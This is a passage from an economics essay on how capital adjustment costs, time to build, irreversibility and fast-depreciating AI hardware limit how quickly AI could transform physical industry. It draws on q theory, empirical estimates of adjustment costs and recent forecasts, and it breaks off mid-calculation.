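# Capital adjustment costs and the speed of AI-driven industrial transformation

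## The question and the ideas it rests on

Capital adjustment costs are what a firm pays, beyond the purchase price, to change its machines, buildings and other durable assets. They include planning, installation, retraining staff, and the output lost while a production line stands idle. Economists added them to their models because firms take time to acquire and install new capital, and models that ignore this delay wrongly predict how investment responds to changes in, for example, interest rates.

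AI has given the old subject of capital adjustment costs a new use. Work done on a computer has already changed quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But power plants have to be physically built, which takes longer. If AI could do most of the work that people now do, how soon would factories, power plants, logistics and the firms that run them change?

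*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the coming decade, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is near the bottom, with a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs' forecast of an extra 1.5 points a year, recorded in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), is in between. At the top, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year.

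Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu adds up the savings from tasks that AI already seems able to help with, while Binder starts from full automation, where AI and robots can do all the cognitive and physical work that production needs. Binder's technical companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), concludes that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, which makes it "a claim about technology rather than economics".

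That seems right about where an automated economy would end up, but less right about how soon it would get there. Even with every technical problem solved, somebody has to build the robots, the factories that make them, and the power plants that run both. By Binder's own estimate, the first doubling of overall production would take several years. So the assumption about how fast capital can adjust also matters.

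### Stocks, flows and doubling times

The capital stock is the quantity of machines, buildings, equipment and other durable assets in use on a given date. Investment is a flow: so much new capital per year. Depreciation, also a flow, is the value that the stock loses each year as things wear out or go out of date. One equation ties them together:

change in capital = investment − depreciation

The accumulation equation gives the yearly change in the capital stock as I − δK, where I is investment, K is the capital stock and δ (delta) is the fraction of the stock that wears out in a year (Groth 2017, *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q*). It is close to bookkeeping, so any forecast about AI has to be consistent with it.

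U.S. fixed assets were worth $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025). Output that year was about $29 trillion. The capital-output ratio, which is the value of the capital stock divided by annual output, was therefore a little over three. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, finds that this ratio has held fairly steady over the long run, but also that most of the capital is not industrial. Excluding housing lowers the ratio to about two, and also excluding government property, such as roads and schools, lowers it to just over one.

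DBnomics' *Table 5.2.5. Gross and Net Domestic Investment by Major Type* (2025) puts depreciation at $4.8 trillion for 2024, a little over 5% of the capital stock. Roughly three-quarters of private investment that year replaced what had worn out, and only the remaining quarter enlarged the stock.

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity growing continuously at a rate g per year doubles every 0.693/g years. That is every 23 years at 3%, about every seven years at 10%, and every year at 69%.

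Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output and wears out at 6.5% a year. This rate is somewhat above the American average, which suits a stock that is shifting from buildings towards machines and computers, since these go out of date sooner. Dividing the accumulation equation by the capital stock shows that the investment rate (new capital as a fraction of existing capital) must equal growth plus depreciation. For capital to grow at 3% a year, the investment rate must be 3% + 6.5% = 9.5%, so the economy must invest 3 × 9.5% = 28.5% of its output. For capital to grow at 10% a year, it must invest 3 × 16.5% = 49.5%.

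| Growth of capital per year | Doubling time | Output spent on replacement | Output spent on expansion | Total invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 19.5% | 0% | 19.5% |
| 3% | 23 years | 19.5% | 9% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 7 years | 19.5% | 30% | 49.5% |
| 26.8% | 2.6 years | 19.5% | 80.5% | 100% |

Nearly a fifth of output goes to replacing worn-out capital. Raising growth from 3% to 10% cuts the share of output that households and government can consume from 71% to about half. The last row shows the upper limit on growth, where people consume nothing and the economy still needs two and a half years to double its capital. Saving more cannot produce yearly doubling at today's capital-output ratio; the economy would have to operate with capital worth only about 1.3 years of output. Binder's estimate depends on such a change, towards an economy that makes mostly machinery, metals and energy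 and runs its equipment for more hours.

The example overstates how easily the real economy could shift from consumption to investment, because it treats output as a single good that can be used for either. Actual output includes haircuts and restaurant meals, which can't be used as capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, where Binder models the changeover sector by sector, starts from the premise that today's economy does not produce enough of "the stuff that makes stuff" to switch to rapid growth at once.

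### Why a fixed workforce holds capital back

The table also assumes that output grows as fast as capital, but output normally grows more slowly. A first lathe lets a machinist get much more done, a second helps a little, and a fifth goes unused.

Economists often describe how output depends on capital and labour with the production function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α (alpha) is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about one third. A is total factor productivity, meaning whatever raises the output from given amounts of capital and labour, such as better methods or organisation. With α at one third, doubling capital without changing L or A raises output by only 26%.

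This changes the worked example a great deal. If the economy keeps investing 28.5% of its output, with the same workers and methods, capital grows by 3% in the first year and then more and more slowly, because each addition yields less output while the cost of replacing worn-out capital rises with the whole stock. Capital levels off about 77% above where it started, with output up by 21%. If the economy invests half of its output instead, growth still stops eventually, after capital has roughly quadrupled and output has risen by 59%.

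Rich countries have kept growing because productivity kept rising. Accumulating capital alone has not produced lasting growth. Jones's accounts for American business show output per hour growing by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. Total factor productivity contributed 2.0 points of that and a rising capital-output ratio only 0.1. Machines mattered more than the 0.1 suggests, because when firms install extra capital in response to higher productivity, Jones's method counts the resulting growth as part of productivity's contribution.

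Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the scarcer input limits production. Firms can turn part of this year's output into next year's capital but not into workers, so labour is the scarcer input. Binder calls labour the critical brake on physical production for the same reason.

AI and robots that replace workers would weaken diminishing returns to capital, since factories can make robots. In the purest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines substitute perfectly for people, and output is A × K plus whatever humans add. Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital then grows at a rate of s × A − δ, where s is the share of output invested. This rate doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so growth continues at the same pace even without new inventions.

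Land and minerals would still be scarce. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by giving natural resources 5% of income, which leaves 95% for capital once machines do all the work. Doubling the capital then raises output by 93%, compared with 26% today.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that if α is even slightly below 1 in such models, diminishing returns come back and growth eventually fades. This is mathematically correct, but the fading can take a long time. In the worked example, with half of output invested and an exponent of 0.95, capital that starts out growing at 10% a year is still growing at almost 8% after a sixteenfold expansion.

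The objection has more force if automation leaves out tasks that production cannot do without. Binder replies that if humans must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move over to it, so production could grow twentyfold before running short of people. That is a fair point about the eventual limit, but it assumes that people can change jobs easily. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the same kind of move with realistic job searches. In its most extreme scenario, almost 18% of workers from cognitive occupations are unemployed by 2030 while other occupations are short of workers. Labour could therefore keep limiting production for some years after AI had made many workers redundant.

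### Capability, software deployment and physical embedding

People discussing the speed of AI often conflate three events that can be years apart. The first is capability, when an AI system can do a task to an acceptable standard at an acceptable cost. The second is software deployment, when people use the system in their ordinary work, on mostly existing computers and networks. The third is physical embedding, when firms have put AI into their plant, vehicles and machinery so widely that production depends on it.

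If engineers demonstrate an AI that plans routes and drives a lorry, a freight company can have the route planner running within weeks. But to use the AI as a driver, the company must buy or refit a fleet, alter its depots, and wait its turn with manufacturers whose other customers want the same vehicles.

Korinek and colleagues estimate the first two events separately. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI affects tasks that account for 14% of the economy's pay, and that workers and firms use it about a tenth of the times those tasks come up. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4% of all work. The tenth is a rough figure. They set it below the 18% of American firms that reported using AI in late 2025 because firms that adopt AI use it for only some of their work. Still, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is plainly wide, even where no construction is needed.

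Their model does not include physical embedding. They leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. In their most extreme scenario, economic growth reaches 15.4% a year by then through cognitive work alone.

The accumulation equation gives a first idea of how long embedding might take. Suppose that firms install AI-ready equipment only when they replace something old or add something new. If capital is not growing and wears out at 6.5% a year, half of the stock would still be the old kind after almost 11 years. The halfway point comes after about seven years if capital grows at 3% a year, and after about four if it grows at 10%. Fast growth speeds up turnover, which is one reason to expect a slow start and a quicker finish. Firms can also refit machines or scrap them early, and they will if the savings are big enough. Binder's estimate suggests that some savings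 would be big enough, since a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock.

Binder regards the delay as minor because software has been spreading faster with each generation, and a few years of diffusion look small beside the uncertainty over whether AI of this kind arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for estimating when the economy will be automated, but less so for a government or firm that will start to respond only once the capability has appeared, because those few years are all the time it will have.

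Most economists expect the delay to be long. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026, they predicted large advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only about 2.5% a year. Their reasons included the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, and the time businesses need to adopt new tools.

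Three frictions can slow AI-driven industrial transformation. Adjustment costs are the expenses of installation, disruption and retraining that a firm pays on top of the price of new capital, and they rise steeply the faster it invests. Time to build is the delay between starting a capital project and using it in production. Intangible capital is the redesigned processes, software, data, training and know-how that a firm has to develop before it can profit from a new technology.

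## Why expanding capital faster costs more

If a firm could buy and install machines instantly at a fixed price, it would not need to plan ahead. Each day it would compare what one more machine earns with what the machine costs to hold, in interest and depreciation, and buy or sell until the two were equal. Dale Jorgenson worked out this rule in 1963. Under it, if a robot could do a worker's job for less, the firm would want more capital and would have all of it at once.

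*Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q* cites evidence from 1979 that firms close only about a third of the gap between their actual and desired capital within a year.

The usual explanation goes back to Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz, who argued in 1963 that changing the capital stock has a cost of its own. *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (Abel and Eberly, 1993) traces the work that followed. Most later models made this adjustment cost convex, so that doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles the cost. Robert Lucas (1967) assumed that a given amount of investment costs less in a firm that is already large. John Gould (1968) used a smooth cost curve with no fixed cost, so that a firm always found it worthwhile to adjust a little. James Tobin proposed in 1969 that firms invest more when the stock market values them highly relative to the replacement cost of their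 capital. Michael Mussa (1977) and Andrew Abel (1983) connected Tobin's idea to adjustment costs by arguing that a firm should expand until the cost of installing one more unit of capital equals what that unit is worth once in place. Fumio Hayashi (1982) showed when share prices can be used to measure that worth.

### The firm's choice

Take a firm that owns K units of capital and pays a price of 1 for each new unit. If it installs I units a year, its yearly cost is

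I + aI²/(2K)

The first term is the purchase price and the second is the adjustment cost. *I/K* is the annual investment rate, so *a* must be in years for the units to cancel. A larger *a* makes faster expansion more expensive. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same function for physical capital.

Suppose a factory with $100 million of equipment needs $20 million more, and a is one year. Spreading the work over two years adds $1 million to the cost, doing it in one year adds $2 million, and doing it in six months adds $4 million. These figures treat K as fixed at $100 million during the work. Faster work costs more because people who hurry make more mistakes and have less time to reorganise their routines. Dividing by K reflects an advantage of size, because a large plant can move workers to another production line while engineers install a machine, but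 a small one may have to stop.

How much should the firm invest? One more unit costs 1 to buy. It also raises the installation bill by aI/K, which is the derivative of aI²/(2K) with respect to I. Marginal q is the value of one more unit of installed capital relative to its purchase price. The firm therefore gains by investing more until

q = 1 + a(I/K)

Solving this for the investment rate gives (q − 1)/a. When a is one year, a firm that values an installed machine at 10% more than its price invests the equivalent of 10% of its capital stock each year.

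The value q is a forecast of everything an extra unit of capital will earn, discounted for interest and wear. Most of this is profit from production, and the rest is a saving on later installation costs, because the same investment disrupts a bigger firm less. A firm that expects robots to raise its profits in two years therefore has a reason to start investing now, whereas a firm in Jorgenson's model would wait until then.

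The table gives worked figures from the formula, for two illustrative values of a.

| Investment rate | Average surcharge, a = 1 | q needed, a = 1 | Average surcharge, a = 3 | q needed, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5% | 1.1 | 15% | 1.3 |
| 50% a year | 25% | 1.5 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 100% a year | 50% | 2 | 150% | 4 |

The last unit costs more than the average unit because adding it makes all the others more expensive to install. At a = 1 and an investment rate of 100%, the average unit costs 1.5 and the last one costs 2.

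In the previous section's example, where the economy invests everything it produces, these surcharges lower the ceiling on yearly growth from 26.8% to 22.6% at a = 1 and 17.9% at a = 3. The shortest doubling time rises from 2.6 years to 3.1 and 3.9 years, respectively. This slowdown is smaller than the one caused by needing capital worth three years of output.

### When share prices reveal q

Nobody can look up marginal q, because it concerns a machine that the firm has not yet bought. Tobin's q, or average q, is easier to find: it is the market value of the whole firm divided by the replacement cost of its capital. Hayashi proved that the two are equal under these conditions:

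- The firm takes prices as given, in what it buys and in what it sells.
- Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling capital and labour doubles output.
- Installation also has constant returns, so doubling both investment and the existing capital stock doubles the adjustment cost. The function aI²/(2K) meets this condition.

Marginal q equals average q when a firm of twice the size could do everything twice over and would be worth exactly twice as much. The firm's value is then proportional to its capital, so an extra unit of capital is worth the same as the average one. Abel later extended the result to some firms with market power, but in general a firm with diminishing returns has an average q above its marginal q.

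Average q can be much higher than marginal q. Suppose a firm's yearly profit is proportional to the square root of its capital, and its capital never wears out. When the firm reaches its optimal size, marginal q is 1 and it has no reason to expand. Yet its market value is twice the replacement cost of its capital, because the early units earn far more than the last one. If a = 1, an investor who mistook this average q of 2 for marginal q would expect the firm to double its capital within about a year. A high stock-market valuation of AI companies is therefore weak evidence of how fast they could profitably build, since it may reflect patents or market power, which more equipment would not increase.

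### How long the gap takes to close

The same equations show how quickly a firm approaches its desired size. Let its yearly profit before investment costs be AK^θ. Here A measures profitability, and θ (theta) is a number below 1 that describes how slowly returns diminish. Ignore depreciation. The investment rule makes capital grow at a rate of (q − 1)/a. The owner must also earn the interest rate r on the value of an installed unit, counting its profit, the installation costs it saves and any rise in its value. This gives

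change in q = rq − θAK^(θ−1) − (q − 1)²/(2a)

The firm stops growing when q is 1 and an extra unit of capital earns exactly r. Near that point, write x for the proportional gap between actual and desired capital. The two equations become approximately

change in x = (q − 1)/a

change in q = r(q − 1) + (1 − θ)rx

Suppose that x and q − 1 both change at a constant proportional rate λ (lambda). Substituting one equation into the other gives λ² − rλ − (1 − θ)r/a = 0. One solution is positive, and along that path the firm would drift ever further from its target. The negative solution, known as the stable root, describes the firm's actual approach:

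λ = [r − √(r² + 4(1 − θ)r/a)]/2

With an interest rate of 8% and θ = 0.5, the root is −0.164 a year at a = 1, so the gap halves in about 4.2 years. At a = 3, the root is −0.082 a year and the gap takes about 8.4 years to halve. These are illustrative calculations and hold only for modest gaps.

Automation weakens diminishing returns, which moves θ closer to 1. With θ = 0.95 and a = 1, the gap takes about 20 years to halve, but the target is also much further away. A 10% rise in profitability increases desired capital by 21% when θ is 0.5, and almost sevenfold when θ is 0.95. The more automated firm takes far longer to reach its target, but it starts out growing at about 8% a year, compared with 3% for the other firm.

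### What the estimates say about a

Economists can use Tobin's q to measure a by comparing firms' investment with their stock-market valuations. If investment hardly responds when valuations rise, a must be large. Some studies of this kind have found very slow adjustment. Lawrence Summers (1981) estimated that only half of the response to a change in the rate of return would take place within 20 years. In the worked example, that would require an a of about ten years, whereas the evidence from 1979, with a third of the gap closed each year, would require about 0.2 years.

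The high figures are hard to believe. Share prices swing far more than investment does, and a model that treats all of those swings as changes in the value of capital needs very large adjustment costs to explain why investment responds so little.

In *Estimating UK capital adjustment costs* (2005), Bank of England economist Charlotta Groth used records of output, wages, materials and capital for British industries between 1970 and 2000, rather than share prices. If installing capital diverts workers from production, a firm's running costs should be higher, for the same output, in years of heavy investment. A firm that minimises its costs over time will balance this extra cost against the later savings from the new capital. Groth looked for the adjustment cost that best fitted this balance.

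Firms also invest for reasons that affect their costs directly, such as adopting a new production method, which could distort the result. To address this, Groth used changes in investment that she could predict from earlier movements in oil prices and in demand from the rest of the economy.

Her main estimate was 1.1, with a 95% range from slightly below zero to about 2.3. Her parameter multiplies running costs rather than the capital stock, so the estimate must be converted to get a value for a. If a year's use of capital costs firms 15–20% of its value, a rough conversion gives 1 to 1.5 years.

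Groth calculated that capital would take about 12 years to return to its long-run level after a change in its cost. In her model, about 28% of the remaining gap closes each year, so half the original gap closes in little more than two years and nearly all of it in 12. Convergence is slower in the worked example, even with a similar value of a, because the speed also depends on how quickly the return to extra capital falls and on depreciation, which the example leaves out. A later version, *Quantifying UK Capital Adjustment Costs* (Groth, 2008), kept the 12-year figure and reported that a 1% rise in q increases investment by 2.5%. At an ordinary investment rate of 13%, this implies that a is three years or more.

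Estimates of the parameter depend heavily on which industries the data cover. When Groth separated them, she estimated it at 1.6 for services and 0.1 for manufacturing, where the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Other versions of her equations gave estimates between 2 and 3.7 for all industries together.

Groth and Khan (2007), in *Investment adjustment costs*, found a similar contrast between countries. Their estimate for the British private economy outside farming was 2.3, or an *a* of roughly two to three years. For 18 American manufacturing industries between 1949 and 2000, their estimates were below 1 in all but two industries and negative in eight. A negative estimate would make fast expansion cheaper than slow expansion. The American data came from Robert Hall's *Measuring Factor Adjustment Costs* (2004), and Groth and Khan describe their results as broadly consistent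 with his.

Hall had used oil-price shocks and military spending to isolate changes in investment caused by events outside the firm, but these events explain little of what any particular industry invests. Groth and Khan had the same problem in both countries. Because there is so little variation to work with, a small change in the equations can change the estimate a lot, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Hall also argued that the shares of income going to capital and labour move too slowly for adjustment costs to be the only cause, so some of what these methods count as installation costs may be something else.

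Groth and Khan estimated a cost function that allowed for two kinds of adjustment cost. In the traditional kind, a firm keeps paying for as long as it expands quickly. In the other, used in many business cycle models, a firm pays only for changes in investment, so moving from 10% a year to 50% is costly but staying at 50% adds nothing. The best fit put at least 92% of the weight on the traditional kind. If the other kind dominated, a long AI boom would be costly only at the start. The data are weak, so this result is not decisive, but it is the best evidence available for using aI²/(2K) in a sustained expansion.

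A reasonable working range for *a* is one to three years for a whole economy at ordinary rates of investment, and *a* could well be lower in manufacturing.

### Can the formula describe growth of 50% or 100% a year?

Almost all of this evidence comes from slow expansion. Each year, British industries invested an amount equal to about 13% of their stock of buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery, and much of that was replacement. Many different cost curves are hard to distinguish with data from such a narrow range. Suppose the last unit costs an extra 13% at an investment rate of 13%, which matches a = 1. If this surcharge rises in proportion to the investment rate, as the quadratic function assumes, it reaches 100% when a firm invests as much as its whole capital stock in a year. If it rises with the square of the investment rate, it reaches 770%.

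Computers are a partial exception, because firms replace them often and their numbers have grown quickly. In the industries Groth studied, annual investment in computers, software and telecommunications equipment equalled 51% of the existing stock, yet she found almost no adjustment cost for this capital. The result surprised her, and she noted that the British data for the 1970s and 1980s were unreliable.

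American studies that Groth cites reached the opposite conclusion. Sung-Bae Mun (2002) put the internal cost at 35 to 60 cents for each dollar spent on computers, against 9 cents for other capital. Michael Kiley (1999) argued that installing computers may cost more than buying them, although he counted software and support as part of the installation. Mun's figures allow a comparison of fast and slow investment. If they refer to the last dollar spent, and if American firms invested at about the British rates, they imply an a of 0.7 years for ordinary capital and between 0.7 and 1.2 for computers. The quadratic function would then be fairly accurate at 50% a year. However, this result depends heavily on the borrowed investment rates, and it may not apply to a steelworks, which is much harder to install than a computer.

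The formula could also overstate the cost of rapid growth. It gives an infinite cost for a company that starts with no capital, although a new factory on an empty site has no existing production to disrupt. *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q* avoids this problem by considering only established firms, but an industry that doubles every year would consist largely of new plants. A company that opens a nearly identical factory every few months should also make fewer mistakes than one that expands once a decade, and if robots do the work, it can copy their training from one site to the next. None of the estimates includes these savings. Individual plants also often invest in bursts, which fits poorly with a smooth cost curve, though the bursts largely average out across an industry.

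### When every firm expands at once

So far the price of a machine has been fixed at 1, however many the firm buys. This is realistic when one bakery orders ovens, but not when every bakery in the country orders them in the same month. The costs counted so far are internal adjustment costs, which arise inside the firm. External adjustment costs arise in the market, when firms that expand at the same time drive up the price of capital goods and the pay of the specialists who install them.

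If the price of a machine rises from 1 to p and the cost of installation stays the same, the firm invests until an installed unit is worth p + a(I/K). At a = 1 and an investment rate of 50%, the last unit costs 1.5 if machine prices stay at 1, and 1.9 if a rush to invest raises them by 40%. The estimates of a do not include this extra 0.4, because Groth's method takes the price of capital goods as given. They apply to an industry growing in an otherwise normal economy, so even exact estimates would understate the cost of a general AI-driven expansion.

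Internal costs use up labour and output that could have gone elsewhere. A higher machine price is an external cost, and it is partly a transfer to the machine's maker, who then has the money and the incentive to build another factory. External costs should therefore shrink as suppliers grow, but suppliers face internal costs and delays of their own as they expand.

Internal costs alone would do little to restrain the most profitable uses of AI. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks at its list price. If its owner expands the robot fleet at 100% a year, the last robot costs twice the list price and takes 12 weeks to pay back with a = 1, or costs four times the list price and takes 24 weeks with a = 3. Both are still very profitable investments, so every firm with suitable work would want to grow faster than that, but robot makers would not have nearly enough robots to sell them.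 A buyer who expected just one year of such savings could pay almost nine times the list price and still break even. In the early years, high prices and long waits for delivery would therefore probably hold firms back more than the internal costs of installing the machines.

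## Irreversible investment, waiting and the financing of AI capital

With smooth adjustment costs, a firm whose machines become slightly more valuable buys slightly more of them. Factories often invest in bursts instead. The economists Russell Cooper and John Haltiwanger studied about 7,000 large American manufacturing plants that operated continuously from 1972 to 1988, using records of equipment sold or scrapped as well as bought. The average investment rate was 12.2% a year. But in an average year, about 8% of plants had investment rates between -1% and 1%, while about 18% had rates above 20%. Those bursts made up about half of all investment.

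Cooper and Haltiwanger tested whether bursts of investment are simply responses to big changes in demand. They built a model with several kinds of adjustment cost and looked for the mix that best matched the data. Plants barely reacted to small changes in profitability but strongly to large ones, and they expanded after good news more readily than they shrank after bad news. Smooth costs alone could not produce this pattern or the years with little or no investment. The best fit combined smooth costs with fixed costs and losses on the resale of equipment.

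### Why firms do nothing, then a lot at once

A fixed cost, such as the output a firm loses by shutting a production line for a week, is the same however much the firm installs. An investment is irreversible if the firm cannot get its money back by selling it. Abel and Eberly added both fixed costs and irreversibility to the standard model. They noted that used capital may sell for much less than new capital because it suits only one firm, or because buyers fear that sellers are offloading their worst machines.

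Take the previous section's firm, with *a* at one year, and add a fixed cost of 2% of its capital stock for each year in which it invests. Before the fixed cost, its yearly gain per dollar of capital is

(q − 1)(I/K) − a(I/K)²/2

This gain is (q − 1)²/(2a) at the best investment rate, (q − 1)/a, and it exceeds 2% only when q is above 1.2. The firm therefore invests nothing when q is 1.19, but invests at a rate of 21% a year when q is 1.21.

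Suppose also that used machines sell for half the price of new ones, and that removing them costs as much as installing them. The firm then sells only if q falls below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 1.2, it just lets its capital wear out. If used machines sold for less than a fifth of the new price, the firm would never sell any, even though it could.

Plants reach these thresholds at different times, so total investment changes more smoothly than any one plant's. Cooper and Haltiwanger found that smooth costs fitted the total investment generated by their own model reasonably well, but models with smooth costs tend to do poorly at turning points, probably because a shock common to all firms pushes many of them over the threshold together. AI that could suddenly replace many workers would be such a shock. Investment might then respond less than the formula predicts while AI is only slightly profitable,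 and much more once it is very profitable. But the evidence comes only from plants that stayed open for the whole period, so we can infer little from it about an expansion that consists mostly of new factories.

### When it pays to wait

Irreversibility also affects when a firm invests. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone a project has something like a financial option, because it may build later but does not have to. Building now gives up that option, so the project's value must exceed its cost by at least the value of the option.

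Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million that would earn $20 million a year, starting a year from now. The plant has no resale value, and the interest rate is 10%. There is a 40% chance that next year's AI will make a much cheaper process possible, in which case the plant will earn nothing after its first year. Otherwise, it will keep earning $20 million a year indefinitely.

If the company builds now, the first year's profit is worth $18.2 million today and the 60% chance of continuing profits is worth $109.1 million, which leaves an expected gain of $27.3 million after the cost of the plant. But if it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the plant turns out to be safe. Waiting therefore gives it a 60% chance of gaining $100 million, and that chance is worth $54.5 million today.

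| Chance that AI makes the plant obsolete | Gain from building now | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $90.9 million | $86.4 million |
| 10% | $81.8 million | $81.8 million |
| 40% | $27.3 million | $54.5 million |
| 60% | −$9.1 million | $36.4 million |

The company should wait whenever the chance of obsolescence is above 10%, even though building immediately would be profitable at any chance up to 55%. Rapid progress in AI can therefore delay investment in the physical economy, because firms expect a better design soon.

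The delay depends on how specialised the capital is. In the 40% case, the company would build at once if it could sell an obsolete plant for more than $75 million. General-purpose robots that can be switched to a new job by a software update should keep more resale value than a production line built for one process, so their buyers have less reason to wait.

Competition can also remove the reason to wait. If a rival builds first and takes enough customers to cut a latecomer's profit from $20 million a year to $15 million, waiting is worth $27.3 million in the 40% case, the same as building now. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' AI spending as partly defensive, since a company that does not invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. A race like this speeds up construction but can leave the industry with more capacity than its customers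 will pay for.

### Hardware that soon goes out of date

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, spread the cost of their AI chips over five or six years in their accounts. The investment analyst Chris Brightman estimates that the chips lose their economic value in about three years (Fortune, 2026). A chip that still works can be too slow to compete. According to CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times faster than its older H100.

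The useful life matters a great deal for profits. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple condition for AI hardware to pay for itself:

yearly revenue ≥ purchase cost/useful life + running costs + r × invested capital

Here r is the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. When r is 10%, hardware costing $100 billion must bring in $26.7 billion a year on top of its running costs if it lasts six years, and $43.3 billion if it lasts three.

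*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) treats short asset lives as less of a problem, because it says a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed the initial outlay within a few quarters. If so, a three-year life is more than long enough to recover the investment. But such quick payback probably depends on demand for computing exceeding supply, and a building boom would eventually end that shortage.

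Because AI hardware is short-lived, the capital stock also shrinks quickly when owners stop buying. At a depreciation rate of 25% a year, it loses half its value in less than three years, compared with almost 11 years at the 6.5% rate used earlier for the whole economy. Most spending therefore goes to replacing old hardware. Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) calculates that replacement accounts for more than four-fifths of AI spending if hardware lasts two years, and over 40% even if it lasts seven.

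Rice (2026) built a growth model with AI hardware and ordinary capital as separate assets in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*. After a disturbance, AI capacity closes half the gap to its long-run level in about seven quarters, whereas ordinary capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. The model is calibrated to advanced economies, and these speeds depend on the depreciation rates Rice chose, but the contrast should hold wherever hardware is short-lived.

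Rice also finds that modest changes in gross spending can cause large swings in measured AI investment while the stock itself moves little. Suppose that hardware wears out at 25% a year and its owner spends 30% of the stock's value on new hardware each year. The stock then grows by 5% a year, and cutting spending by a sixth, to 25% of the stock's value, stops that growth.

Because chips last only a few years, a firm that buys too many won't have the excess for long, so it has less reason to wait before investing than a firm building a steelworks. For the same reason, a boom in chip investment adds little lasting capital unless firms keep replacing the chips.

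### Can an overvaluation leave lasting capital?

Under q theory, high share prices encourage firms to build even if the investors who set those prices are wrong. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which investors are too optimistic about AI for a while. The model has three main parts:

- Capital grows at a rate of ψ log q − δ, where δ is depreciation and ψ (psi) measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. Higher adjustment costs mean a lower ψ.
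- AI capital does workers' tasks. As firms add more of it, the return on capital stays level instead of falling, until AI reaches a limit set by data, power or what organisations can absorb.
- Owners of capital save more as they get richer, and accept a lower return on their wealth.

Together, these can give the economy two resting points, one with little capital and no AI in use, and one with much more capital and AI in wide use. Below a threshold between them, correctly priced shares lead the economy back to the low-capital state, while above it they can support growth towards the high-capital state.

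An economy that starts in the low-capital state can cross the threshold as follows:

1. Investors come to believe that AI capital will earn an extra return, and bid up its price.
2. Firms invest faster. Owners of capital consume less in order to pay for this, and interest rates rise.
3. Firms start using AI, which shifts income to owners of capital. They save more, so a larger capital stock no longer has to earn as high a return.
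4. The extra return fails to appear, and investors gradually lose their optimism.
5. If capital has already passed the threshold, valuations fall but the new capital is still worth maintaining, and the economy goes on to the high-capital state. If not, valuations crash, firms stop replacing all the capital that wears out, and the economy returns to where it began.

In the January 2026 version, Caballero argued that such a boom needs intermediate adjustment costs. If they are very low, firms can build so easily that the price of capital stays close to its replacement cost, so no large capital gains sustain the boom. If they are very high, firms would build quickly enough only if share prices were implausibly high. In that version, he also treated the boom as rational, since optimism could justify itself as long as investors kept sharing it.

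The July version drops the condition about intermediate costs. Its boom depends on investors being wrong, and whether the boom succeeds depends on how quickly they learn. High adjustment costs still make success harder because optimism has to last longer. In Caballero's illustrative example, the threshold is 11% above the starting capital stock. If q stayed 15% above its long-run level, capital would cross the threshold in about two years. If investment responded half as strongly and the threshold did not move, it would take about four years.

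These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real economy, and nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. Caballero cites a 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fall around major AI releases. The fall is consistent with investors expecting more saving and lower interest rates, but they could also be seeking safer assets because they expect AI to disrupt the economy.

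In the example, Caballero also assumes that all capital wears out at 5% a year. That is reasonable for buildings and power stations but far too slow for chips. After a failed boom, the buildings, power stations and grid connections would be much more likely than the computers to remain useful.

### What AI firms' spending implies about productivity

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify what firms are spending on it. They add up capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. For 2026 they rely mainly on the companies' forecasts, and for 2027 they make their own estimate.

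| Year | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
| 2026 | $755 billion |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion |

They assume that in 2022 the companies were only replacing worn-out capital. At a depreciation rate of 25%, spending of $155 billion implies a capital stock of $620 billion. In their model, the amount of capital that a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of B, the companies want capital worth 620 × B. Their total spending from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion, must then cover the expansion and four years of replacement:

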